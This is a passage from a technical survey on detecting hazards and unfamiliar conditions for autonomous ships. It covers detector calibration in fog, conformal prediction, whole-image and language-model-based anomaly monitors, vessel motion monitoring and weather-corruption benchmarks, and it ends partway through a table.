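Calibration figures for a vessel need a breakdown by condition, because an overall figure can hide a large error in fog. For example, a detector might assign a confidence of 0.9 to every detection but have an accuracy of 0.9 in clear weather and 0.65 in fog. Its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, is then zero in clear weather and 0.25 in fog. In a test with 1,900 clear-weather detections and 100 from fog, overall accuracy would be 0.8875 and the calibration error only 0.0125.

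A low calibration error doesn't make a detector's confidence scores useful. If 65% of its boxes in fog were correct and it gave every one a score of 0.65, its calibration in fog would be perfect, but a planner couldn't use the scores to tell hulls from wave crests.

For a detector, a correct label on a badly placed box is at best partly right. Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, set out two common ways to handle this. Detection ECE counts a detection as right if the class is correct and the box overlaps the true one by more than a set IoU, such as 0.5. It then replaces accuracy in the formula with precision. Localisation-aware ECE (LaECE) also gives credit for how well the boxes fit, and uses for each bin the gap

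$$\bigl|\text{prec}(m) \times \text{IoU}(m) - \text{conf}(m)\bigr|$$

where IoU$(m)$ is the average overlap of the correct detections. It computes the error for each class and averages the results. If the 180 correct detections in clear weather overlap the true boxes by 0.7 on average, the first measure gives an error of zero and the second gives $|0.9 \times 0.7 - 0.9| = 0.27$.

As in panoptic segmentation, a tiny shift can sharply lower the IoU of a distant object. If the box around a container one pixel high is one row too low, the detection is wrong under both measures, even though it is accurate enough to steer the ship clear. Popordanoska and colleagues allow other similarity measures in their definition, and a marine test would need a more forgiving one at long range.

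Measured calibration also depends on which boxes are kept for the calculation. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* criticizes the common practice of applying the same confidence cut-off, 0.30, to every detector. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022) add in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* that deleting duplicates and weak boxes can discard useful information about uncertainty. They also found that detectors often look well calibrated on their top class while the probabilities for the other classes are poor. Those other probabilities matter when, for example, a detector gives an object 0.6 for "boat" and 0.4 for "swimmer".

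None of these measures counts objects that the detector failed to box. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Oksuz and colleagues that moved a detector from one set of road scenes to another. At the chosen threshold, only 13% of the detector's boxes were wrong, but it missed 58% of the objects. Perfect calibration of the boxes would not have recovered those missed objects.

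### Recalibration and its limits

Temperature scaling, a simple repair for overconfidence, divides all the raw scores by one number $T$ before computing the confidences:

$$\sigma(x/T)_i = \frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 1 give the first class a confidence of 0.91 at $T=1$ and 0.69 at $T=2$. Changing $T$ never changes the order of the classes. Engineers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled images kept out of training. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve from the model's confidence to its observed accuracy, as long as the curve never falls.

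In the fog example, a detector that scores each class separately would need a temperature of about 3.5 to lower its 0.9 scores to 0.65. The same setting would also lower its 0.9 scores to 0.65 in clear weather, where 90% of those detections are right, so no single temperature suits both conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new surroundings, notes that temperature scaling assumes labelled examples are available from the conditions of use, and that recalibrating without them is difficult. Calibration can also worsen unevenly, by class, object size or region of the image. At sea, the strip near the horizon would be an obvious place to check.

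The nearest marine results concern a related quantity, the chance of detecting an object at a given distance. *Real-Time Controlled Safety Metric for Use in Autonomous Systems of Safety Relevance* (Shyshova, Jiang and Söffker, 2025) estimates it for a simulated 110-metre inland vessel, using published measurements for cameras, radar and lidar. The combined sensors had a 90% chance of detection at 452 metres in clear weather, 270 metres in rain and 221 metres in fog. A planner can use such figures directly, and they account for missed objects, which calibration leaves out. But the formula for combining the sensors treats their errors as independent, although fog can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time. The figures also don't show whether a confidence score of 0.9 on a particular box is accurate.

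*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) studied confidence estimates in two road-scene detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, one using several cameras and the other lidar. Standard recalibration improved the estimates in familiar conditions but failed to adapt to changed ones. The paper's method also estimates how densely the training data cover the region around an object's features, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. It did better in both familiar and changed conditions. This approach seems sensible for ships because it links confidence to novelty, but it has not yet been shown to work on wave crests and sun glitter.

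Correcting a detector's confidence scores doesn't restore lost detection accuracy. Taylor and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues on city scenes with artificial fog. Isotonic regression cut the localisation-aware calibration error from 18.5% to 10.0%, but the boxes were still less accurate than in scenes without fog.

### Ranges and sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a range or set of answers instead of a single one, and uses past errors to decide how large it must be. Suppose a detector has marked the waterlines of 99 boats, and the true waterlines are known. If the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is 6 pixels, the software reports the next boat's waterline as the detected position plus or minus 6 pixels. If that boat is seen under the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so the range has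 a 90% chance of containing the true waterline.

For $n$ calibration examples and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, the software uses the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest error. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, because larger errors produce wider ranges.

A valid range may still be too wide to be of much use. In the earlier example of a camera 2 metres above the water, a margin of 6 pixels either way turns a distance of 250 metres into a range of 143 to 1,000 metres. With the camera 20 metres up, the same margin gives a range of 233 to 270 metres.

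A predicted box is correct only if all four of its true edges fall within their predicted ranges. The standard correction gives each edge a quarter of the accepted error rate, so a 90% guarantee for the whole box requires 97.5% for each edge. Ries and colleagues tested ranges with a 90% guarantee per edge, which guarantees at least 60% for the whole box. On three sets of driving scenes, the ranges contained 72% to 75% of the true boxes.

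They then scaled each range by the variance from loss attenuation, so that clear objects got narrow ranges and difficult ones wide ranges. On CODA, a set of unusual road scenes, the average overlap between the widened box and the true one rose from 45% to 51%, while coverage fell from 72% to 70%. The detector was trained on a different dataset, but Ries and colleagues drew the calibration examples from CODA, so the test changed conditions for the detector and not for the calibration. The result shows that conformal prediction can work with a detector in unfamiliar surroundings once someone has labelled examples from those surroundings.

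To classify an object, the software adds labels to a set, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold. If "boat" has 0.6, "buoy" 0.25 and "swimmer" 0.15, a threshold of 0.8 gives the set {boat, buoy}. A penalty on long sets makes them shorter and more useful. In one of the driving datasets, with a 99% guarantee, it cut the average set from 3.5 classes to 1.8.

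If the detector has no class for shipping containers, no such set can contain a container's true class. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that forcing the method to give a single answer makes matters worse, because an OOD input can then get a very high confidence. That confidence reflects how firmly the calibration data rule out every other class. A container may fit "buoy" and "swimmer" so badly that the method chooses "boat" with near certainty, even though the container fits "boat" badly too.

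### Why the guarantee lapses

The ranking argument requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Fog breaks this condition. If errors are generally larger in fog, a foggy example is no longer equally likely to take each of the 100 places in the ranking, so the 90% figure no longer follows.

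The guarantee also holds only on average. If clear weather makes up 90% of a voyage and fog 10%, coverage of 95% in clear weather and 45% in fog still averages 90%. Because fog persists, the failures would occur close together, perhaps throughout a whole encounter.

Taylor and colleagues measured how this plays out for missed objects. They used conformal risk control, a variant that sets the detector's confidence threshold to limit the expected share of objects missed per image. It picks the highest threshold $\tau$ for which

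$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average share missed in $n$ calibration images. Objects without a box count as missed, which closes the gap left by ordinary calibration.

When the limit on missed objects was 20%, a single threshold calibrated on a mixture of bad weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and one calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for each condition brought the misses back within the limit but produced many false detections. There were 1.6 to 6.2 per image in the bad-weather set and 43 to 117 per image at night, which a vessel could hardly act on.

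Theory offers a weaker guarantee for changed conditions. It allows for more errors the more the new conditions differ from the calibration conditions, but in practice nobody knows how large that difference is. Calibrating separately for each condition avoids this problem but requires data from all of them. By the formula above, a limit of 1% needs at least 99 calibration images per condition, even if the detector misses nothing. A thousand frames of one container in one fog bank would not be enough, because they are nearly identical. The vessel must also identify which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not distinguish fog from other conditions.

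## Monitors that judge the whole image

Whole-image monitors compare the current image with images from normal operation and raise an alarm if none is similar. The comparison can use pixels, learned features or a written description of the scene. Unlike anomaly scores for individual detections, these monitors don't need a bounding box. They also don't need a list of conditions, whereas calibrating separately for each kind of weather helps only if the ship's system can identify the current weather.

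### Rebuilding the picture

Autoencoders work with the pixels. In the version that *Towards Anomaly Detection in Dashcam Videos* (2020) sets out, an encoder turns the input $x$ into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder turns that list back into a picture $\hat x$. Training on ordinary scenes minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the rebuilt picture. The short list can't hold every detail, so the network learns to store what ordinary scenes have in common. The same sum then serves as the anomaly score for new pictures.

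Averaged over a whole picture, this score is almost useless for detecting distant obstacles. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the average squared error on ordinary seas varies from 0.010 to 0.012 with the waves. Even if the network got all 20 pixels of the distant container as wrong as possible, the average over a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel picture would rise by only 0.00001.

Reconstruction error is more useful when it is mapped across the image. *Fast Region of Interest Proposals on Maritime UAVs* (2023) trained an autoencoder on drone images of open water and used the areas with the largest errors to decide which parts of a picture to transmit. With a transmission budget of 5%, this method found 70% of the objects in one dataset and 40% in another, well above the other methods tested. In one comparison, the autoencoder found 86% of the objects when everything above the horizon was removed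 and 47% when it was left in, because the training images contained no sky and the autoencoder reconstructed it badly. A ship's camera nearly always has sky in view, and often a coast or a pier, so far more of the image would have to be removed.

### Distance from familiar scenes

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an input, with similar inputs getting similar lists. A monitor can store the embeddings of many normal scenes and measure how far a new scene's embedding is from them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every embedding to length 1 and uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training embedding as the score. This avoids the Mahalanobis distance's assumption that the features of each class form a single Gaussian cloud.

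Many monitors use cosine similarity instead, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ of length 1, the two measures are linked by

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2\,(1-\cos(a,b))$$

so they agree on which stored scene is closest.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tried methods of varying complexity for comparing a road scene with the training images. The method that needs the least computation measures the scene's similarity to the average training embedding. A single average fits badly when normal scenes come in several kinds, such as harbours and open sea. Comparing the scene with the nearest stored scene avoids this problem.

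Keser and colleagues took embeddings from large networks trained on very varied images, such as CLIP and DINOv2, and modelled how densely the training scenes fill each region of the embedding space. This approach identified unfamiliar road scenes better than existing methods did. Discarding the flagged images also improved the average accuracy of a separate segmentation network on the rest. The monitor does not depend on the internals of that network, so engineers can replace one without retraining the other.

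Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, recorded the usual range of each neuron in a late layer of the detector on 500 city street scenes. The monitor counts the neurons outside their ranges and raises an alarm if the count is unusually high compared with 100 further normal images. It flagged 3 of 100 ordinary test images and all 100 from each of two other driving datasets, one of them also recorded in a German city. A new camera on a vessel might therefore trigger constant alarms from a monitor like this. With mild artificial noise, it flagged only 7 of 100 images, although the detector was already finding far fewer objects.

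The closest marine test of nearest neighbours used video from surveillance cameras on fishing trawlers. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues found in *Addressing Generalization Failure in Deep Detection Models for Fishing Trawler Video Analytics* that detectors did much worse in fog, darkness and other difficult conditions missing from their training data. A standard statistical test on autoencoder features couldn't separate those conditions from familiar ones, because frames from one stretch of video are so alike that they never match the full variety of the training set, even when every frame is familiar. Comparing each batch of frames only with its nearest neighbours in the training set solved that problem.

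But the batches had to be large. With 100 images, the method recognised the difficult conditions in only 5% of trials. With 500, it recognised them in 99.9%, but also raised a false alarm for 11% of familiar batches. At one image per second, collecting 500 images takes more than eight minutes, during which a ship moving at 15 knots travels nearly four kilometres. The trials also drew images at random from the test videos, so real batches of consecutive frames would be less varied. The method is therefore reasonable for detecting gradual changes such as nightfall, but unsuitable for detecting obstacles such as a floating container.

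### The NTNU monitor

Christensen and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) use GPT-4o, a vision-language model that accepts images and replies in text, to describe the scene in one sentence before computing an embedding. They instruct the model to focus on objects and hazards that matter for navigation and to leave out the vessel itself and the people on board. This prevents a deckhand in view from causing an alarm, but it might also cause the monitor to miss a fire on the vessel's own deck.

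A second model, which handles only text, turns the sentence into an embedding $e$. The monitor compares it with the embeddings $e_i$ of 1,000 sentences about normal scenes, all written in advance in the same way, and computes

$$s = 1-\max_i \frac{e_i\cdot e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the new sentence and the closest normal sentence in the store. If the closest match to "a sailing boat passes a pier" has a similarity of 0.85, the score is 0.15. If the closest match to "shipping containers float across the channel" has a similarity of 0.70, the score is 0.30.

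To choose a threshold, Christensen and colleagues scored each of the 1,000 normal sentences against the other 999, because a sentence compared with itself would score zero. They took the 95th percentile of these scores, 0.2375. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when a new sentence's similarity to every stored sentence is below 0.7625.

The normal pictures came from ABOSHIP PLUS, a maritime dataset, and the test used 100 more of them. The researchers also made ten synthetic anomalous scenes, including a dock on fire, sheets of ice and floating containers. The monitor flagged all ten, along with about 4% of the normal pictures. It processed 0.5 to 1 image per second.

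Ten staged scenes are too few to establish how often the monitor would miss a real hazard. The false-alarm rate mostly reflects the choice of threshold, since a threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of scenes like those in the store. Even a 4% rate would mean frequent alarms if the monitor acted on every image. The rate could also be much higher in a harbour that the store doesn't cover. If the store contains near-identical frames from the same trips, each has a close match among the others, and the threshold will be too strict for anywhere else.

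### Fast and slow

The NTNU monitor is adapted from one that Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) described for drones and cars in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. In their design, a fast monitor checks every observation for anything unusual. A slow language model runs only after an alarm and decides whether the unusual thing is dangerous.

On a computer small enough for a drone to carry, the fast monitor needed about 0.05 seconds to detect objects and embed a description of them. GPT-4, reasoning step by step in the cloud, took 19 seconds on average, long enough for a ship at 15 knots to cover 146 metres. Newer models may well answer sooner, but calling one for every frame would still be wasteful because nearly all frames are ordinary.

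The fast monitor was also more accurate at its narrower task of sorting normal scenes from unusual ones. On written scenarios for a flying taxi, a small embedding model was 93% accurate, against 86% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. The small model had an advantage because its stored scenes covered nearly everything normal in that simulated world. Accuracy depended heavily on the variety of the stored scenes, so for a ship, a few pictures from each of many harbours should help more than thousands from one.

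The slow model is needed because an unusual scene isn't necessarily dangerous. In a test flight, a keyboard on the ground set off the fast monitor, and the language model correctly let the drone continue and land. In the flying-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 flagged 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones as needing a safety response.

The drone has to stay safe while the slow model works. Sinha and colleagues assume a maximum waiting time and plan a route to each of several safe areas, with all the routes identical until that time is up. The drone can therefore start moving at once and still reach any of the areas, and it usually slows down. In 500 simulated flights, it always reached the area that the language model chose. A planner that kept safe routes available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that waited for the answer before planning succeeded in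 15%. On the NTNU vessel, an alarm likewise triggers a slower model that selects a cautious manoeuvre.

Some of the slow reasoning can happen before any alarm. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) had a language model list ways a mission could go wrong, such as coming too near a person. During operation, their software flags a description if it is closer to one of these dangers than nearly all known safe descriptions are. An unfamiliar seabird should cause no alarm, because it resembles none of the dangers.

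On text descriptions of boat scenes, this method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on dangerous and safe scenes) of 0.97 with the best of three embedding models. The other two scored 0.81 and 0.72. The best reasoning model, queried at run time, reached 0.83. On data from a real walking robot, the best embedding model from the boat test scored only 0.73. The method also relies on a list again, though a broad one, so it could miss a hazard unlike anything on the list.

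### What these monitors miss

A small object barely moves an image embedding. Suppose a network computes the embedding by averaging the features of 1,000 equal patches, and a container changes one of them completely, to features at right angles to the rest. The similarity to the same scene without the container is then

$$\frac{0.999}{\sqrt{0.999^2+0.001^2}} \approx 0.9999995$$

In a plain average over the image, a change in the clouds would have a far larger effect than a container 20 pixels wide and one pixel high. Many networks give conspicuous patches more weight, so the container's real effect could be greater than the average suggests, but a container that small is not conspicuous. Hashemi and colleagues note the same difficulty with a detector's neurons, since a pedestrian who fills little of the picture influences only a small fraction of them.

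A written description avoids this problem if it mentions the object. "A container floats ahead" is an unusual sentence whether the container covers 20 pixels or 20,000. But if the vision-language model misses the container and writes "calm sea with a distant ferry", the monitor receives a normal sentence and can't detect the container at any threshold. Christensen and colleagues report no results by size or distance, so their test doesn't show how small or distant an object must be before the model starts to miss it.

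Other work suggests that models miss small things first. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026) tested small vision-language models on pictures from drones and boats. Most of the models agreed on vessels, but in simulation distant people were the hardest to detect, even though the models were asked directly whether anyone was there. An open request for a one-sentence description does not tell the model to check for people, and it leaves less room to mention a distant swimmer in a crowded harbour.

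Wrong descriptions also reduce accuracy. In simulated driving scenes, Sinha and colleagues built the text from the output of an object detector. The anomaly in one test was a stop sign pictured on a billboard. The detector sometimes missed it, and often described an ordinary stop sign as "an image of a stop sign", which is close to a description of the anomaly. The best accuracy was 70% with these descriptions and 94% after the researchers corrected the lists of objects by hand. A smaller embedding model did worse as the number of objects in the scene grew, which would be a drawback in a crowded port.

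Text embeddings work better than image embeddings in new surroundings. When Sinha and colleagues removed from the store all the routes on which anomalies occurred, a monitor using CLIP's image embeddings flagged 57% of normal scenes, up from 5%. A monitor using text embeddings from a large model flagged 19%. A vessel entering an unfamiliar port would still get many false alarms at that rate, but the image monitor would be unusable there.

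The NTNU monitor also needs a cloud connection for every image, even in its fast stage. The test vessel used a 5G link in a harbour, but a ship in mid-ocean has no 5G coverage. Response times also vary. In 500 calls to GPT-3.5, Sinha and colleagues measured an average of 3.1 seconds, and 5% of replies took longer than 4.3 seconds. The vessel's software must not treat a missing reply as a sign that the scene is normal.

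A system that runs entirely on board is possible, but it might miss some hazards. The drone's computer could detect objects and embed the text with the large model in about 0.35 seconds, faster than the NTNU monitor. However, its open-vocabulary detector may miss a hazard that nobody put on its list. A small vision-language model on board would need no list, but it would be more likely than a large one in the cloud to overlook distant objects.

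### Watching the vessel's motion instead

A rudder can jam or a position sensor can fail while the camera shows an ordinary sea. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025) developed a monitor for such faults, called ODDIT, in *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*. A digital twin is a software model that runs alongside a real system on the same data. ODDIT's twin uses quantities such as speed, roll, heading and rudder angle, but no images.

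ODDIT takes the vessel's last 60 states, one second apart, and predicts the next 60 with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. An autoencoder trained on normal motion rebuilds each predicted state. If the rebuilding error exceeds the training average by more than three standard deviations, the monitor raises an alarm, ideally before the vessel reaches that state. Isaku and colleagues say they chose this threshold to avoid missing abnormal states, although a lower threshold would miss fewer of them.

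They tested ODDIT on five simulated vessels, two of them underwater vehicles. With the threshold adjusted to catch 95% of abnormal states, it wrongly flagged less than 0.3% of normal ones when the current suddenly strengthened, and between 1% and 17% when the position readings became noisy. Extreme rudder angles were harder to detect, and false alarms reached 35% for a small underwater vehicle at the largest angle. In the test with the sudden change in current, comparing predicted with actual states worked about as well as the autoencoder.

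A monitor that checks the vessel's speed, heading and rudder angle, but not camera images, cannot detect a container dead ahead until the vessel turns or hits it. A camera monitor would not detect the vessel drifting off course across an empty sea, because the images would look normal. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the sensor data, the surroundings and the model's outputs together, and checking for gradual changes over many inputs as well as for single unusual ones.

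## Telling weather, light and sea state from a new object

Fog and a drifting container can produce the same anomaly score. In the earlier energy example, a score of −3 could come from a container in sunshine or a ferry in fog, so a threshold that flags the container also flags the ferry.

An alarm that only means "unusual" doesn't provide the information a vessel needs about fog or a container. Fog weakens every detection in the picture, so the vessel needs an estimate of how far its camera can still see. For a container, which occupies one place, it needs the bearing and distance.

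### What bad conditions cost a ship detector

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, measured how much accuracy detectors lose when familiar objects become harder to see. They applied 25 kinds of artificial damage, called corruptions, to marine test pictures. Fifteen came from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for everyday photographs, and include noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and low contrast. Four were new: rain streaks, drops on the lens, sun glare and objects partly hidden from view. Five each combined two corruptions, such as rain and fog, and the last combined two chosen at random for each picture.

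Each corruption had five levels of severity. The software traced how light bends through drops on the lens, using 60 drops at the mildest level and 300 at the worst. The radius of the glare grew from 50 to 90 pixels in a picture 1,080 pixels high.

The pictures came from three datasets. SeaShips has 7,000 images of six ship types, taken from shore. The Singapore Maritime Dataset (SMD) was also filmed mostly from shore. SSAVE has 827 images from Belgian waterways, taken from a barge or a drone. The corrupted test sets are SeaShips-C, SMD-C and SSAVE-C.

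The main measure is the share of accuracy that a detector retains under corruption $c$:

$$\text{rmAP}^{50}_c = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{mAP}^{50}_{s,c}}{\text{mAP}^{50}} \times 100\%$$

mAP⁵⁰ is the average precision over all classes, counting a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The top of the fraction is its average over the five severities $s$, and the bottom is its value on clean pictures. A detector that scores 0.90 on clean pictures and averages 0.45 under a corruption retains 50%.

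Wang and colleagues trained 13 detectors from four families (YOLOv8, SSD, NanoDet-Plus and RT-DETR) without adding the corruptions to the training images. The table gives the percentage of performance that five of them retained on SeaShips-C.

| Corruption | YOLOv8n (smallest) | YOLOv8x (largest) | SSD-R50 | NanoDet-Plus-m | RT-DETR-R50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops on lens | 98.3 | 99.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
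| Sun glare | 95.5 | 96.7 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 95.7 |
| Fog | 95.0 | 98.2 | 89.0 | 72.5 | 99.4 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 75.5 |
| Low contrast | 57.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 | 49.2 | 93.8 |
| Frost with fog | 41.7 | 60.4 | 41.4 | 24.3 | 56.3 |
| Low contrast with drops | 40.5 | 52.4 | 47.6 | 25.9 | 67.9 |
| Average of all 25 | 79.1 | 85.4 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 84.6 |

YOLOv8n lost 43.0% of its accuracy in low contrast, 1.7% with drops, and 59.5% with both. If the two effects simply multiplied, the combined loss would have been about 44%. In one example, a YOLOv8 model detected a cargo ship under either condition alone but missed it when Wang and colleagues applied both. A monitor that checks each condition against its own limit would therefore underestimate the effect of such combinations.

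Scores on clean pictures do little to predict these losses. All five YOLOv8 models scored between 99.2 and 99.3 on clean SeaShips pictures, but the largest kept noticeably more of its score under corruption than the smallest did. The largest was also slower, running at 56 frames per second compared with 153 for the smallest. No model family did best under every condition. RT-DETR, for example, handled low contrast well but rain badly.

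YOLOv8n retained less on average on the other two datasets, with 71.3% on SMD-C and 74.6% on SSAVE-C. In fog, however, it retained more on SMD-C (90.2%) than on SSAVE-C (78.1%). SMD contains some real fog, and Wang and colleagues think training on it probably helped.

### What the synthetic weather leaves out

YOLOv8n's 5% loss in ImageNet-C's "fog" may be a poor guide to real haze, because ImageNet-C adds fog without regard to distance, whereas real haze hides distant objects first. ImageNet-C's contrast corruption moves every pixel towards the picture's average brightness, which has the same form as the haze equation, $g = ft + A(1-t)$, with one value of $t$ for the whole picture. YOLOv8n's 43% loss in low contrast may therefore be a better guide to dense haze.

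None of the 25 corruptions changes the waves, so the benchmark does not test the effect of sea state. It places artificial glare on the top edge of a ship's bounding box, regardless of the sun's position, and adds no glitter to the water. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their severity levels depend partly on human judgement. They cite earlier work in which gains on artificial corruptions carried over to real conditions, and call for testing whether the same holds for real marine images.

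The benchmark also contains no novel objects. It measures how many familiar ships a detector misses in bad conditions, but not whether a novelty monitor would wrongly flag those ships as new.

### Measuring the condition itself

The most useful measurement of fog is how far one can see through it, because authorities restrict traffic by visibility. *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (Feng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists minor restrictions when visibility is below 2,000 metres, strict ones below 500 metres and a complete stop below 50 metres.

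Their method estimates visibility from a detector's accuracy. They used a game engine to create 12,312 images of marine traffic with known visibility, then related detection accuracy to visibility. Suppose a detector's accuracy is 60% when visibility is 500 metres and 80% when it is 1,000 metres. If haze-removal software raises the accuracy on the 500-metre images to 70%, it has restored visibility to about 750 metres. A distance is much more informative for a navigator than a general image-quality score. But computing accuracy requires labelled images, so the method is better suited to comparing haze-removal software ashore than to monitoring under way.

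On board, the horizon can serve as a rough substitute. The earlier formula $y = fh/d$ gives how many pixels below the horizon a point on the water at distance $d$ appears. With a camera 20 metres up and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, water that fades into haze 40 pixels below the calculated horizon suggests a visibility of about 500 metres. As with obstacle distances, the estimate is much less precise from a low camera. At a height of 2 metres, a tilt error of up to a tenth of a degree can turn a true visibility of 500 metres into an estimate anywhere from 350 to 870 metres.

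A missing horizon is not a reliable sign of danger. From 20 metres above the water, the horizon is about 16 kilometres away, so mild haze can hide it while a container one kilometre away remains clear. In a harbour, buildings may hide it in any weather.

To detect drops and dirt on the lens, the software needs to check each region of the picture separately. A drop 100 pixels across covers 0.4% of a 1,920 by 1,080 picture, so it hardly affects the average sharpness, but it could hide a container 20 pixels wide. As the ship rolls, the scene shifts across the picture while the drop stays on the same pixels, so a patch that remains blurred is probably on the glass. Clear sky and calm water also look plain in every frame, so the software may have to wait for the ship to turn before it can determine whether the lens is clean in those areas.

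Software can calculate where the sun's reflection will appear from the time, the ship's position and its heading. On flat water, the reflection lies directly below the sun, as far below the horizon as the sun is above it. Waves spread the reflection into glitter, because tilting the surface by 5 degrees moves the reflected sun by 10, so the zone where glitter is expected must be wider in rougher seas. Recording this zone as an area of poor camera visibility is safer than ignoring anomaly scores there, because a float could be drifting in it.

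These checks on the horizon, the lens and the glitter follow from simple geometry, but only trials at sea can show how often they fail.

### Tolerating the weather while flagging new objects

Another approach is to make the novelty score less sensitive to weather. Most existing scores depend heavily on appearance. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared photographs of new kinds of object with unusual renderings of familiar kinds. Even when both sets looked about equally different from the training pictures, the scores detected the unusual renderings more readily than the new objects.

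*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposed a test containing familiar objects in ordinary pictures, familiar objects with a changed appearance, and new objects. Only the new objects should raise an alarm, so the test penalises detectors that mistake a changed appearance for a new object. The paper's own score, SEM, combines two probabilities. One comes from the network's deep features, which reflect both what an object is and how the picture looks. The other comes from simple statistics in the early layers, which reflect only how the picture looks. The combination is meant to cancel the effect of appearance and leave the effect of content. In fog, both probabilities should fall, so a ferry's score should stay steady.

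*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested many methods this way on everyday photographs. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen new object gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. Most methods lost more than ten points when the pictures of familiar objects included blurred, noisy or stylised ones. On new classes that resembled known ones, softmax's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which first sorts classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

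More varied training helps somewhat. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of distortions, raised one feature-based score from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result for such classes in that test. The best method in a later comparison, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), was ASH, which dates from 2022, so progress seems slow.

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should tolerate changed appearance. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a monitor should detect such changes because they can make a network's output unreliable. Zhang and colleagues favour tolerating them, because a person would not call a blurred dog an unknown animal and because systems often discard the prediction for anything flagged. Both points are sound, and at sea they apply to separate alarms,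 because a navigator wants to know about fog but doesn't want every ferry in it reported as an unknown object.

### When the fog covers both

Full-spectrum tests usually change the appearance of familiar objects but show new ones in clean images. At sea, fog affects both the familiar ferry and the unfamiliar container. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* by applying the same corruption, at its highest severity, to both familiar and new images. The table gives AUROC on everyday photographs, averaged over 15 corruptions.

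| Method | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.6% | 26.3% |
| DART (their method) | 96.1% | 89.1% |

A result below 50% means the ranking has reversed, so the monitor would tend to rate a familiar ferry as more unusual than the unfamiliar container beside it. Changing the threshold cannot correct this. Both methods that scored below 50% compare new images with stored features of the training images. Lee and colleagues suggest that the stored features no longer match those the network computes from damaged images.

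DART avoids stored training features. It keeps two running averages of recent features, one for images that it takes to be familiar and one for images that it takes to be new. If an image lies at distance $d_k$ from the familiar average and $d_n$ from the new one, its anomaly score is in effect

$$s = \frac{d_k}{d_k+d_n}$$

Both averages move as conditions change. An image at distance 6 from the familiar average and 2 from the new one scores 0.75.

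The main tests suited DART unusually well because half of the images in each batch were new. A ship may go months without meeting a novel object. DART always divides a batch into two groups, so it would have to calculate its "new" average from familiar boats if the batch had no novel objects. Lee and colleagues report that DART still works when only one image in 100 is new, provided the averages start in the right place, but a ship would normally meet new objects far less often than that.

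### The same problem in segmentation

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Generalize or Detect?* that training a segmentation network only to handle changed conditions, or only to detect new objects, can harm its performance on the other task. They trained networks on ordinary city streets and tested them on two sets of road scenes that combined new objects with changed conditions. ACDC-POC has 200 pictures taken in bad weather or at night, with new objects added by an image generator. MUAD is entirely computer-generated. The table shows what share of ordinary pixels each network wrongly flagged as new when set to catch 95% of the new objects' pixels, and how well it labelled known classes on ACDC-POC.

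| Training | Ordinary pixels flagged, ACDC-POC | Ordinary pixels flagged, MUAD | mIoU on known classes, ACDC-POC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.5% | 72.8% | 46.9 |
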